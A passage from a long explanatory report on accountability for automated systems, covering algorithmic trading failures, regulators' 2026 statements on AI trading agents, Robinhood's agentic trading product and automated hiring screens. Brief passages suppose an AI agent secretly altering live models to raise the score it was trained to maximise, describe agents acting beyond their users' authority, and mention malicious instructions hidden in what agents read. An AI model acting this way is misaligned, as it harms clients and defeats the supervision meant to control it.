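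All of these sanctions were against the firm. The UK notices do not name the trader, and they sanction no manager for the missing block or the forgotten limit. Citigroup's spokesperson told The Standard that the matter arose from "an individual error". The trader's error did start the order, but the trader also found and cancelled it. The more serious mistakes were the missing block and the unreviewed limit, which had been in place for years.

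### Two Sigma: changes that nobody approved

Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager, used computer models to forecast the performance of securities and decide what to buy and sell for clients. In January 2025, the SEC (2025) announced a settlement with two of the firm's companies over their failure to address known vulnerabilities in these models and related failures of supervision. A timeline by Caixin Global (2025), a business news outlet, dates the vulnerabilities from early 2019 to late 2023 and the inadequate supervision from 2021 to 2023.

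The SEC brought a separate case against the employee at the centre of it. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Jian Wu secretly altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. He had told the firm that they produced unique forecasts. According to the SEC, his changes made them effectively copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, and he received millions of dollars in incentive pay as a result. The sources cited here report no court ruling on these allegations.

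Copying a forecast can do harm even if the forecast is good. Suppose a fund puts $10m behind each of two models because it wants two independent forecasts. If the second model copies the first, the fund has unknowingly put $20m behind one forecast. The SEC alleges that the changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies, and that this cost certain clients at least $165m.

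The controls that might have helped Knight or Citigroup would have been of little use here. Each order could be normal in size and price, and a kill switch helps only if someone has a reason to press it. The people who could have acted were those who knew about the weakness and had the authority to fix it, and they had years to do so. If a modeller can change a live model without anyone's agreement, the model in use may no longer be the one that was approved.

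Two Sigma repaid the $165m to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to $90m in civil penalties, some of it for a separate breach of the whistleblower protection rule. The settlement named the two companies but no manager. Wu admitted in August 2023 to making unapproved changes, and the firm dismissed him, according to Caixin Global. The SEC wants a court to fine him, make him give up his gains and bar him from working for investment advisers. He also faces criminal charges, but prosecutors described him as a fugitive, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC-Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025).

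FINRA's registration rule for developers would not have covered his work at these companies, because the rule applies to brokers and the companies were investment advisers. Even if the rule had applied, an exam in market rules would hardly have stopped a deliberate fraud, if that is what it was.

### When the firm pays

The regulators fined the firm in all three cases and took no public action against a manager. The only individual they charged was an employee accused of deceit. Employers may have disciplined people privately, since they can dismiss staff or cut bonuses without publishing anything. Even so, the lack of public action against managers is awkward for rules that are supposed to hold named people accountable.

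Some good arguments support fining the firm. Many people contributed to the failures at Knight and Citigroup. At Knight, a technician missed a server, but other people had left Power Peg in place nine years earlier, moved its counter without testing it, and written no procedure for installing code. It would be unfair to make one of them answer for $460m. The firm can also repay clients, as Two Sigma did, and pay for better controls, which few individuals could afford to do.

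A fine on the firm falls mainly on its shareholders, most of whom had no say in its trading limits. Executives who approve a loose limit may collect their bonuses and leave before the limit fails. If they expect the firm to pay the fine, they have less reason to spend money on a control that may never be needed.

Regulators can sanction a senior manager over a technical failure when the facts are clear enough. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the UK bank TSB, £81,620 over a botched move to a new IT system in 2018. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its main supplier properly. TSB's failure wasn't a trading one, but the case suggests that a regulator needs one project, one executive clearly in charge of it, and a specific check that the executive should have made. A case over an unreviewed price limit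 would be harder to make if several executives could each say that the limit was someone else's responsibility.

More punishment of individuals could also fall on the wrong people. A junior employee's mistake is usually easier to prove than a manager's neglect. A different Citigroup case gives some idea of this risk, though it did not involve an algorithm. Hong Kong's securities regulator fined the bank HK$348m in 2022 for misleading clients about share trades over a decade. The bank dismissed Ian Weir, a London sales trader, who said he had become a scapegoat for its failures. Employment judges ruled the dismissal unfair and wrongful, and the bank settled with him (Claims Journal, 2024).

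### What the duty does before anything fails

Defenders of personal accountability can reply that counting fines misses most of its effect. A senior manager who may one day have to show that she took reasonable steps has a reason to ask, before anything goes wrong, who owns each limit and when anyone last reviewed it, and to keep the answers. Most of the benefit would then be failures prevented, which don't appear in regulators' published orders.

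Some of the ten trading firms the FCA reviewed sent even minor changes to a senior manager, which is some evidence that managers took the duty seriously. But the review did not test whether fear of personal liability was the reason.

One limitation of the three cases is that regulators investigate firms that failed and rarely write about near misses. The cases do show that people can have a duty and still not ask the right question. By May 2022, the senior managers regime had covered Citigroup's London broker for six years, yet nobody had reviewed the pandemic-era limit for more than two years. At Knight, the chief executive's duty led to a report and a set of signatures, but not to an examination of the router.

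The preventive effect is plausible, but it probably depends on how narrowly the firm defines each duty. "Responsible for electronic trading" is too broad to make anyone think about one percentage in one control. If a manager's record had stated that she owned the price limit and had to review it by June 2020, she would have had to review it or knowingly miss the deadline. The effect must also depend on managers believing that a regulator might act, so it will weaken if fines on individuals remain very rare.

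### AI agents on the staff

Regulators spent much of 2026 explaining how these duties apply to AI agents, which are systems that plan steps towards a goal and carry them out with outside tools. So far, regulators have kept the existing rules.

In January, Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, reported in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that brokers were moving from discussing AI agents to early practical use. The agents they were exploring included some that generate trading strategies and execute trades, with varying human oversight, and others that write and test software or investigate signs of market manipulation. A broker could therefore have one agent trading and another checking the trades, with its human supervisor further from both.

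Ruppert warns that an agent may act without human approval or beyond the authority its user intended, and that people may struggle to trace how it reached a result. Agents may also lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision relies on, he says. FINRA created no new duties, and its existing rules still apply. Rule 3110 covers the supervision of people, so a broker presumably has to satisfy it by supervising the staff who deploy the agent and set its permissions.

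The Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of UK financial firms on 26 October. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that humans made and carried out. The survey covered the whole financial sector, and the firms that answered may not be typical, so it does not show what share of trading firms have agents placing orders.

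A week earlier, the FCA had published examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI, without creating new requirements. It found that many firms still under-invest in governance. Some had added governance only after deployment, and others had failed to change their monitoring when their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The FCA expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems, and it expects firms to define what triggers escalation to a person. Firms should also be able to explain who oversees their AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

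Four UK regulators, including the FCA, issued a joint statement on 30 October through their Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Poultney (2026) summarised its message for the legal news service Law360 on 2 November: organisations that deploy agents remain responsible for their use and for complying with existing law. But the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) is about personal agents that act for consumers. It supports the general principle but does not explain how a trading firm should supervise an agent on its trading desk.

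The FCA's reminder of 24 November accompanied its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for firms and technology providers. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls it needs, both in real time and under stress.

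This means a senior manager cannot blame the agent or its vendor, but it leaves unclear what counts as reasonable steps when an agent can choose its own route to a goal. Approving the agent only at deployment looks inadequate if it can later rewrite the code it runs or retune a model. Two Sigma's experience suggests restricting what the agent can change and requiring a person to approve changes to live models.

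An agent could also make individual sanctions rarer. The only person regulators charged in the three cases allegedly meant to deceive his employer. If an agent with the same access altered 14 models because that improved the score it was trained to maximise, there might be no deceitful employee to charge. The regulator could then pursue only the firm and, if it could prove that granting the access was unreasonable, the manager who granted it.

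## AI agents that trade for retail customers

A trading firm that deploys an AI agent remains responsible for it, as the FCA and other regulators repeated in 2026. Responsibility is less clear when a retail customer brings an agent to a broker. Robinhood, a US broker with about 29 million customers, began allowing this on 27 May 2026 with a beta product called Agentic Trading. The product accepts agents built by other companies and lets them place orders without the customer's input on each one.

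### What the customer controls

The customer connects an agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems use outside services. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* suggests instructions such as buying $100 of a stock whenever its price falls 2% or more in a day. The agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only in a separate account the customer has funded for it.

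The other controls Robinhood (2026) listed at the product's launch are a notification of every trade, a live feed of the agent's activity, and a one-tap way to disconnect the agent.

These are simple versions of a trading firm's controls. The deposit is an authority limit, and the notifications are a form of monitoring. The disconnect button is weaker than a kill switch if the customer product works like the version Robinhood's staff tested. Under the *AI Agent Agreement* for those employees, disabling the agent stops new instructions but does not cancel orders Robinhood has already received.

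The deposit is probably the best of these controls because it works even when nobody is watching, but it may not cap every loss. Agents could at first trade only shares, but can now trade options and, since about the start of September, cryptocurrencies, according to Stocktwits' *Why Is HOOD Stock Up 3% Overnight?* (2026). Robinhood warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment.

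At a European trading firm, the trader and someone independent of the trader must both monitor the algorithm. A retail customer using an AI agent has to do the jobs of trader, risk manager and compliance department alone, and the agent may trade while the customer is at work or asleep.

On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced its own in-app agents, which run on models from OpenAI and other AI companies and need no technical setup. By default the customer approves each trade, so a human is in the loop, but the customer can switch approvals off. Robinhood also plans "Loops", standing instructions that an agent can carry out overnight. If approvals are off and the customer is asleep, no human is on the loop to supervise the agent. Under Robinhood's *Cortex Agreement*, its other assistant, Cortex, executes nothing until the customer taps a final confirmation button.

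### What the broker disclaims

Robinhood states in its disclosures that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. The customer assumes all risk for the agents' orders and must make sure that the agents work as intended, even though Robinhood warns that they can misinterpret instructions and that their strategies may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time.

Robinhood said at launch that if a trade seemed wrong, its support staff could review what the customer had asked for and what the agent had done. This is consistent with the disclaimer if staff review trades only after a problem comes up, but it suggests that Robinhood could monitor more than it promises to.

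Robinhood's disclaimer about third-party agents makes more sense for an agent that the customer chose and connected than for one inside Robinhood's app. Robinhood selects the in-app models, and in the employee terms it says it operates the tools and interface around the model. Yet on 31 October, the product page for the in-app agents, *Put institutional power to work*, still carried the disclaimer.

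*Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports Robinhood's position that hosting agents is not financial advice and that using one is like asking the internet or a friend. The comparison is reasonable for a suggestion that the customer can ignore, but much weaker for an agent that places the order. A friend also has no stake in how often the customer trades, whereas Robinhood earns money when it sends customers' orders to trading firms, as The Information explains.

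### One bad trade and four parties

Suppose a customer deposits $5,000, turns off approvals and tells her agent to buy $100 of a stock every time it falls by 2% or more in a day. One morning the stock opens 3% down. She meant the agent to buy once that day, but it checks the price every minute and buys another $100 each time. After 50 minutes it has spent the full $5,000. If the stock then falls by 20%, she loses $1,000 instead of the $20 she would have lost on a single purchase.

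Suppose also that one company built the agent and another supplied the model inside it. The table roughly summarizes each party's position. The last column lists claims someone might bring, but no court has settled whether they would succeed.

| Party | Can see | Can stop | Might face a claim over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | notifications, the activity feed and her balance | the agent and any open orders | orders that manipulate the market |
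| Broker | each order and each use of its tools | orders, or the agent's access | breach of its duties as a broker |
| Agent's developer | the instruction and the agent's steps, if it keeps logs | the agent, by changing or suspending it | careless design, misleading claims or unregistered advice |
| Model provider | the text sent to the model and its replies | access to the model | a defective model or misleading claims |

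Only the customer knows for certain what she meant. Fifty notifications would alert her if she were looking at her phone. Robinhood could see 50 identical orders arriving a minute apart, but each would be small and fully funded, so the limits that the Market Access Rule requires might not block any of them. A check for duplicate orders could catch them, or could let them through because they resemble a deliberate plan to buy gradually.

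I think the developer can best prevent this mistake, because it can test how the agent handles an ambiguous instruction and make the agent ask for clarification before trading. The model provider is further from the loss, since it may not know that any order was filled, and the developer's software may have caused the repetition.

These parties often overlap. When a customer connects Claude Desktop, Anthropic makes both the agent and the model. With an in-app agent, Robinhood is the broker and also built much of the agent, so it has more control over the error and would find it harder to blame an outside developer.

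A claim against Robinhood may never reach a court. The employee terms send disputes to arbitration under the firm's ordinary customer agreement, so a similar customer dispute would probably go to arbitration too. An arbitrator's decision doesn't bind later cases, so even a win for the customer would do little to settle the law.

No single federal law divides liability among the developer of an AI agent, the company deploying it and its user, as Bill Pan notes in an article for The Epoch Times. In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill on liability for AI agents, but it deals with hacking and would not help a customer whose agent bought too many shares.

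### A contract can move the loss but not the duty

Robinhood's disclaimer is an arrangement between the firm and its customer about who bears a loss. Customers with self-directed accounts normally bear investment losses anyway, so the disclaimer matters mainly because it extends this to losses from an agent's mistakes.

Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that would waive compliance with the Act or with the rules made under it. If a rule requires Robinhood to supervise an activity, a customer cannot waive that regulatory duty by accepting the firm's terms.

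But that protection is useful only if the duty applies. Regulation Best Interest, for example, requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a security. Robinhood says it isn't recommending anything, and if that is correct, there is no duty to waive. But the disclaimer cannot remove the duty if an agent's suggestion counts as Robinhood's recommendation. Much of the legal argument therefore depends on how the agent's actions are classified, which Robinhood's own description cannot settle.

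The employee terms come close to this boundary. Testers who enable autonomous trading accept that they may not see certain information before a trade, even information the law requires someone to display. They also give up claims over this "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law", which leaves open how much of the clause is enforceable.

Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, identify a similar problem with investment advice. If an autonomous agent's recommendations count as advice, someone has to be the adviser. That could be the developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the tool. The lawyers say the SEC may decide who it is through case-by-case enforcement, with years of litigation.

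Responsibility for market manipulation is even harder to assign by contract. The employee terms make testers responsible for manipulative orders even if they did not intend them. A contract may make the tester pay for the consequences, but it cannot establish the intent that the law requires. In futures markets, for instance, spoofing is the offence of placing an order with the intent to cancel it before execution. A customer who only told her agent to make money did not have that intent. The CFTC, which regulates those markets, reminded firms in December 2024 that existing rules apply to AI, but the Husch Blackwell lawyers note that it did not explain how to prove intent when an autonomous system chose the orders.

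### Thirteen questions for the SEC

Seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee raised many of these problems in a letter to Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, on 23 June (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). The most important of its 13 questions for accountability is whether a customer's use of a third-party agent changes or removes any of the broker's obligations, including supervision and Regulation Best Interest. The lawmakers also ask when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, what liability developers bear, and whether an agent must act in its user's best interest.

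The lawmakers also ask whether the SEC gave any platform formal approval or guidance for the launch, and whether it has required controls such as order-size limits, approval procedures and transaction logs. They ask about agents that act on invented information or on malicious instructions hidden in what they read, and, finally, whether Congress needs to pass a law.

The signatories requested written answers from the SEC by 31 July. None of the sources cited here reports a reply. The signatories belong to the minority party in the House, so they cannot by themselves force the SEC to respond.

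Before Robinhood's launch, Atkins, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, called it an error to think AI requires an entirely new regulatory regime. He said the SEC would not dictate which models firms use, and that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". He spoke for himself, not for the whole Commission.

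Atkins's principle works well when a firm chooses a tool and uses it on its own trading desk. With Agentic Trading, how it applies depends on who deployed the agent. For an outside agent, Robinhood can plausibly say that the customer deployed it. That is much less convincing for an agent that Robinhood offers in its own app, and on a natural reading of Atkins's words, Robinhood would be responsible for it. He did not discuss this case, so the SEC could still disagree.

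### How many customers use agents

The lawmakers also worry that agents trained on similar data could buy or sell together and make markets more volatile. For that to happen, agents would have to control a lot of money. Customers had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July, according to The Information, and some appeared to use them mainly for research. By 29 September, Robinhood counted over 150,000 customers with such accounts, about 0.5% of its total.

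Robinhood also announced that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts describes these uses as transactions, but Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists tools for looking up prices and simulating orders as well as placing them. That is about 200 uses a day for each customer with an account, and many could be price checks.

According to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, Robinhood expects customers to put only a small part of their money into these accounts at first. At that scale, herding by Robinhood's agents seems unlikely to move a large company's stock, though it could move a thinly traded one. The in-app version could change this quickly because it requires little technical skill. IT之家 also reports that Robinhood has not compared the returns of customers with agentic accounts to those of other customers, so it is unclear whether the agents make users money.

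### Brokers that restrict agents

Charles Schwab, a much larger broker with $13.3 trillion in client assets, has been more restrictive. Pan quotes its chief executive, Rick Wurster, telling analysts on 14 October: "We are blocking unauthorized agents who try to log in on behalf of clients." Wurster objected to outside agents that use a client's login details and operate in Schwab's systems without the broker's controls.

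Like Robinhood, Schwab plans to connect outside models through MCP. The main difference is that Schwab would give them narrower permissions. For example, a model could retrieve balances or research, but Schwab would block it from moving money.

JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October that the bank would not let every outside agent into its systems. He also warned customers who give agents access to their bank accounts that "there's a liability transfer". He was not talking about trading, but he and Robinhood seem to agree that the customer bears the risk of choosing an outside agent. JPMorgan's restrictions at least reduce the number of agents that can cause a loss.

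Some of Robinhood's competitors limit agents in other ways. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* reports that Public, another retail broker, requires customers to approve an agent before it goes live, and that the crypto exchange Coinbase relies on strict limits that users set on trade size and spending. In the invented example, a daily limit of $100 would have kept the customer's loss to $20. Approval before launch would have helped only if she had noticed that "every time" could mean every minute.

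## How an automated hiring screen reaches a rejection

A job applicant usually cannot see what a screening tool did with her application, whereas a retail customer can look up what her trading agent bought. The employer's recruiters may never check what the tool did either. The ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), a guide from the UK's data protection regulator, describes a typical case. The software searches an application for certain words, skills or qualifications and then scores or ranks it. If the score is below a threshold, the software may reject the applicant before a recruiter can review the application.

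Several people have set rules by then, most of them before she applied. Arrangements vary, but a typical screen divides the work like this:

| Step | Who sets the rule | Does anyone see the individual applicant? |
|---|---|---|
| Job criteria | hiring manager and recruiter | no, because nobody has applied yet |
| Résumé parsing | vendor | no |
| Knock-out questions | employer | no |
| Score or rank | vendor builds the model, recruiter often sets the weights | no |
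| Threshold | employer or recruiter | no |
| Recruiter's view | vendor designs the display, recruiter chooses how far down to read | yes near the top, often not near the bottom |
| Rejection notice | employer writes the template | usually not |

### From the job description to a score

Suppose an employer advertises for customer service staff and receives 1,000 applications. The hiring manager asked for two years' experience, and a recruiter entered that requirement in the system. If six months would have been enough, the software will apply the manager's mistake to every applicant.

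The software first parses each résumé into fields such as job titles, dates and skills. The vendor decides how the parser works. If the parser misreads an unusual layout and drops a job, the applicant may seem to have no experience, and every later step will use the faulty record. A recruiter could spot the error only by opening the original résumé.

Knock-out questions have yes-or-no answers. The ICO's *Key findings*, part of a March 2026 report on automated recruitment, describes employers using them to filter out people who lack the right to work in the UK or a required skill or qualification. The ICO does not count the result as a "decision" under data protection law, because the software enforces a fixed rule without evaluating the person. This is easy to accept for the right to work but more debatable for a required skill, since somebody at the employer had to judge that the job needs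 it.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, argues that employers should record the source of each such filter and who may override it, rather than hide the filters inside an opaque score. The employer could then at least tell an applicant which filter excluded her.

The software scores or ranks the remaining applicants. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, recruiters set the weights in a typical "fit" score, for example by making adaptability count for more than resourcefulness. But the vendor's model estimates how adaptable each applicant is, using evidence that may come from a written application, a personality test or a computer game. A recruiter can therefore choose a sensible weight for a trait that the model measures poorly.

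Some models learn what to look for from earlier hires. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* gives the example of a tool trained on a company's successful hires for a role, all of them men in their mid-to-late 40s. That tool can put women and younger applicants at a disadvantage even if nobody writes a rule against them.

### Keywords, language models and AI interviews

Older filters look for particular words, so an applicant who writes "client relations" may get no credit from a filter that searches for "customer service". *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026) simulated this problem with 1,000 candidates, half of them qualified, whose wording varied widely. The keyword filter rejected 239 of the 500 qualified candidates, or 48%. Semantic matching, which compares meanings instead of exact words, rejected 51.

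But about 39% of the candidates who passed the semantic match were unqualified, compared with 10% for the keyword filter. The paper therefore recommends using semantic matching to find candidates for a person to evaluate, not to reject people automatically. Its results depend on how much the wording varied in the simulation, so they don't measure how many qualified people real employers lose.

A large language model can compare a whole résumé with a written rubric and give reasons for its ranking. The recruiter can state a rule in ordinary language, such as "prefer people who have dealt with angry customers". Such a rule is easy to write, but predicting how the model will apply it is harder.

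The outcome depends heavily on how the employer or vendor prompts the model. Scoring one résumé at a time takes little compute, but according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, the scores are poorly calibrated across candidates. Giving the model the whole list suits shortlisting better, but the order of the résumés can affect the ranking. An applicant could miss the shortlist because of her résumé's position in the list, which nobody chose as a criterion.

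The same review warns that employers should also check the model's reasons against the résumé, since a plausible explanation can be wrong. It cites a comparison in which GPT-4's ratings of real résumés showed limited agreement with recruiters' ratings. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may do better or worse.

Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, tested two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 600 constructed pairs of résumés and jobs. In one procedure, the model judged each pair in a single call. In the other, an agent for the employer and an agent for the candidate exchanged evidence and updated their judgements before deciding.

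GPT-5.5 advanced 39.3% of applications with two agents and 33.3% with a single call, while Opus 4.7 advanced 35.5% and 34.0%, respectively. The two-agent procedure also rejected some applications that the single call had advanced. No change to the single call's threshold could reproduce the set of applications that two agents consistently selected. An employer could therefore change who reaches a recruiter without changing the model. These results do not show whether the people who advance would be better employees.

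Unlike a filter, an AI interviewer collects new information. *Better Together* (2025) describes a conventional process in which recruiters shortlist people from their application materials and a keyword-based résumé score. Its experiments added an AI interview before that review, and the recruiter could then receive a report on the interview. The interview may help someone who has a thin résumé but answers questions well.

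If all 1,000 applicants in the invented example did a 20-minute interview, the employer would have about 333 hours of recorded answers to review. A recruiter would probably read the reports and listen to very few of the recordings.

HR Dive reports a survey of nearly 1,400 full-time workers in which 34% of companies used AI for interviews, and half of those companies let the AI conduct the interviews. Some employers in the survey used AI to assess tone or collect facial recognition data. The ICO also found tools that evaluated speech to predict personality, but it saw no examples of employers using biometric data, for instance to detect emotions in video interviews.

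### Rejection by low ranking

With a threshold, the moment of rejection is clear. If the pass mark is 60, an applicant who scores 59 fails, and the system can record the rejection. A ranking can exclude applicants without formally rejecting them. The software sorts the 1,000 applicants, and the recruiter reads from the top until she has enough people to interview.

*Better Together* describes a conventional process in which recruiters have no fixed decision rule and the number of people they shortlist depends on the number of interview slots available. Suppose the recruiter opens 120 files and fills every slot from them. The applicant in 121st place loses her chance, although neither the recruiter nor the software rated her unsuitable. Her place also depends on who else applied. The same application might rank 90th out of 600 or 150th out of 1,000.

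People review only the applicants who advance, so no human is involved in screening out the other 880. The vendor of such a tool can still truthfully say that the tool never rejects anyone, and the employer that a person chose everyone it interviewed.

The ICO frequently saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one of its case studies, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager submits them.

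The manager's behaviour is understandable, because at five minutes each, 1,000 applications would take 83 hours to read, while 120 would take ten. Requiring managers to read every file without giving them the time to do it will probably change very little.

In another ICO case study, the employer says that a red score doesn't necessarily rule out an interview. But the employer doesn't track how often reviewers offer a job to a candidate with a red score. If they never do, a red score may amount to a rejection despite the policy. Reviewers may also have read the red files carefully and agreed with the tool each time, so the employer would need to know how many they opened.

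The final rejection notice seldom reveals any of this. The software can send a standard email as soon as an applicant fails a threshold. If it ranks applicants instead, it may send nothing until the recruiter closes the job weeks later, if it sends anything, so a late rejection doesn't show that anyone read the application. According to Enhancv's *AI Hiring in 2026* (2026), 50.5% of US job seekers were rejected without a word in the previous year, and 64% of that group suspected an algorithm. The 64% figure rests on applicants' guesses, and Enhancv sells help with résumés, so it may benefit from such suspicions.

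### What 120 good files cannot reveal

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 applicants are men and 400 are women. The tool advances 90 men and 30 women to a recruiter, who carefully reads all 120 files.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 600 | 400 |
| Advanced | 90 | 30 |
| Turned away unseen | 510 | 370 |
| Selection rate | 15% | 7.5% |

The women's selection rate was 7.5% and the men's was 15%, a ratio of 0.5. US guidelines on employee selection use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which says a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group (Barach, 2026, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*). Here that would be 12%, or 48 women, but the tool advanced only 30.

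The recruiter could not have discovered this from the 120 files. Three-quarters of them came from men, but the files would be identical if only 200 women had applied, and the 30 women who passed would then be 15%, the same rate as for men. To tell the two cases apart, she needs to know how many men and women applied, including those she never saw. Her review also can't repair the gap, because she can remove people from the 120 but can't add any of the 370 rejected women.

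An employer can detect the gap from outcome statistics, using only each applicant's sex and result. Most of the tools the ICO looked at had an optional demographic question at the end, which employers used to monitor bias rather than to make decisions. Some employers held monthly bias reviews, but many hadn't fully assessed whether their results were discriminatory.

The ratio doesn't show why the rates differ. The cause might be a biased model or a real difference in relevant experience. The ratio is also unreliable for small groups. If 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women advance, the ratio is 0.67 and the tool fails the test. If one more woman advances, the women's rate rises to 20%, and the tool still fails, but now because the men's rate of 15% is too low relative to the women's.

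Checking each step separately can hide a problem. If women pass each of three successive steps at 85% of the men's rate, every step satisfies the four-fifths rule, which sets the threshold at 80%. Over all three steps, however, women advance at only 61% of the men's rate. An employer should compare the groups' selection rates across the whole process, then look for the step or steps that caused any difference.

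Barach proposes a way to find the individual applicants a tool has harmed. The tool scores each applicant again after the details that reveal or stand in for a protected characteristic, such as sex or age, are changed to those of the favoured group. If a rejected applicant would then advance, a person should review the case. In a test on US census data, reviewing 5% of decisions this way found 55% of the people whom those details had harmed. The census records were not job applications, and the method misses any stand-in the auditor has not identified.

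Failing the four-fifths rule is a warning sign of discrimination but does not prove it. The underlying claim in US law is disparate impact, which means that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. According to the National Law Review, an employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity.

President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate impact claims low priority, and in June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the federal disparate impact guidelines violate the Constitution. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still allows these claims, though, and California, Illinois and New Jersey have written them into their own laws.

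An ICO audit in 2024 found that UK vendors had often borrowed the rule to test their tools too, according to Cloisters' *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO’s recent audit outcomes report*. Cloisters, a barristers' chambers, thought this was a worrying sign that some vendors did not understand discrimination law.

### How many employers reject people without review

The best recent US figures on adoption come from SHRM, an association of HR professionals, which surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025. It found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting and 39% used it somewhere in HR. Use in HR was 60% among extra-large organisations and 33% among small ones. Large employers receive many applications, so the share of applicants who encounter these tools is probably higher than 27%. But some of these organisations may use AI only to write job adverts or schedule interviews.

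A study for the European Commission found that a quarter of workplaces in Europe used algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally made, including in recruitment (Euronews, 2025). In the UK, the ICO reports that 70% of employers in a 2025 survey by the Institute of Student Employers expected to use more AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years.

Survey figures on rejection without human review differ widely. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports that 65% of employers say AI automatically rejects candidates before any human review, and 14% say it rejects more than half of them. In a Resume Genius survey of hiring managers, also from 2026, only 6% said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. Another 19% said it screened some people out using rules that humans had set, according to CPA Practice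 Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*.

Both companies sell help with résumés, so a commercial motive doesn't explain the difference. The wording may explain some of it, because a manager whose system rejects everyone without a work permit could answer yes to the first survey and choose "rules set by humans" in the second. The ICO cites a UK survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, which falls in between. It found that 37% of respondents automated rejections entirely.

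The ICO's own evidence is more detailed but covers fewer employers. During 2025 it contacted 37 employers that it thought likely to use automated recruitment tools, reviewed their documents and sometimes watched demonstrations. Most thought it unlikely that they were making automated decisions in the legal sense. In the *Introduction* to its report, the ICO says that 16 of them probably were.

That is 43% of a group chosen because it seemed likely to use the tools, so it is not an estimate for all employers. The employers also took part voluntarily, and the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* describes the exercise as neither an audit nor an investigation. But the result suggests that surveys will miss some automatic rejections, because an employer whose managers click "reject" on every red score could honestly report that a person makes the decision.

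## What the law requires of the human in a hiring decision

If a manager clicks "reject" on every red score, the ICO treats those rejections as automated, even if she believes she decided each case. Several laws protect applicants only when people had little or no part in the decision, so employers need to know when a decision counts as automated and what a reviewer must do to change that.

The main laws give different answers.

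| Law | When it applies to a rejection | What it requires of a person |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | software alone made the decision | to step in if the applicant asks, where an exception allows the decision at all |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | there was no meaningful human involvement | to step in if the applicant asks |
| AI Act (EU), from 2 December 2027 | the employer used a high-risk recruitment tool | to oversee the tool, with the power to override it |
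| Local Law 144 (New York City) | the tool played the predominant role | no specific duty |
| Privacy rules (California) | the employer used the output without human involvement | to analyse the output, if the employer wants to stay outside the rules |
| Senate Bill 26-189 (Colorado), from 1 January 2027 | the output materially influenced the decision | to review the rejection on request, where commercially reasonable |
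| House Bill 3773 (Illinois) | the employer's use of AI discriminated | no specific duty |

### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble lists online recruitment without any human intervention as an example.

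The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, even though it is worded as a "right". An employer can therefore break it even if no applicant ever objects.

An employer may automate the decision only if this is necessary for entering into a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. Necessity would be easier to argue with 10,000 applications than with 50. An employer that relies on necessity or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. She can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

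These restrictions apply only if the decision is *solely* automated, and Article 22 doesn't define how much a person has to do to change that. A single click might be enough if the preamble's phrase "without any human intervention" is read literally.

### When the score is the decision

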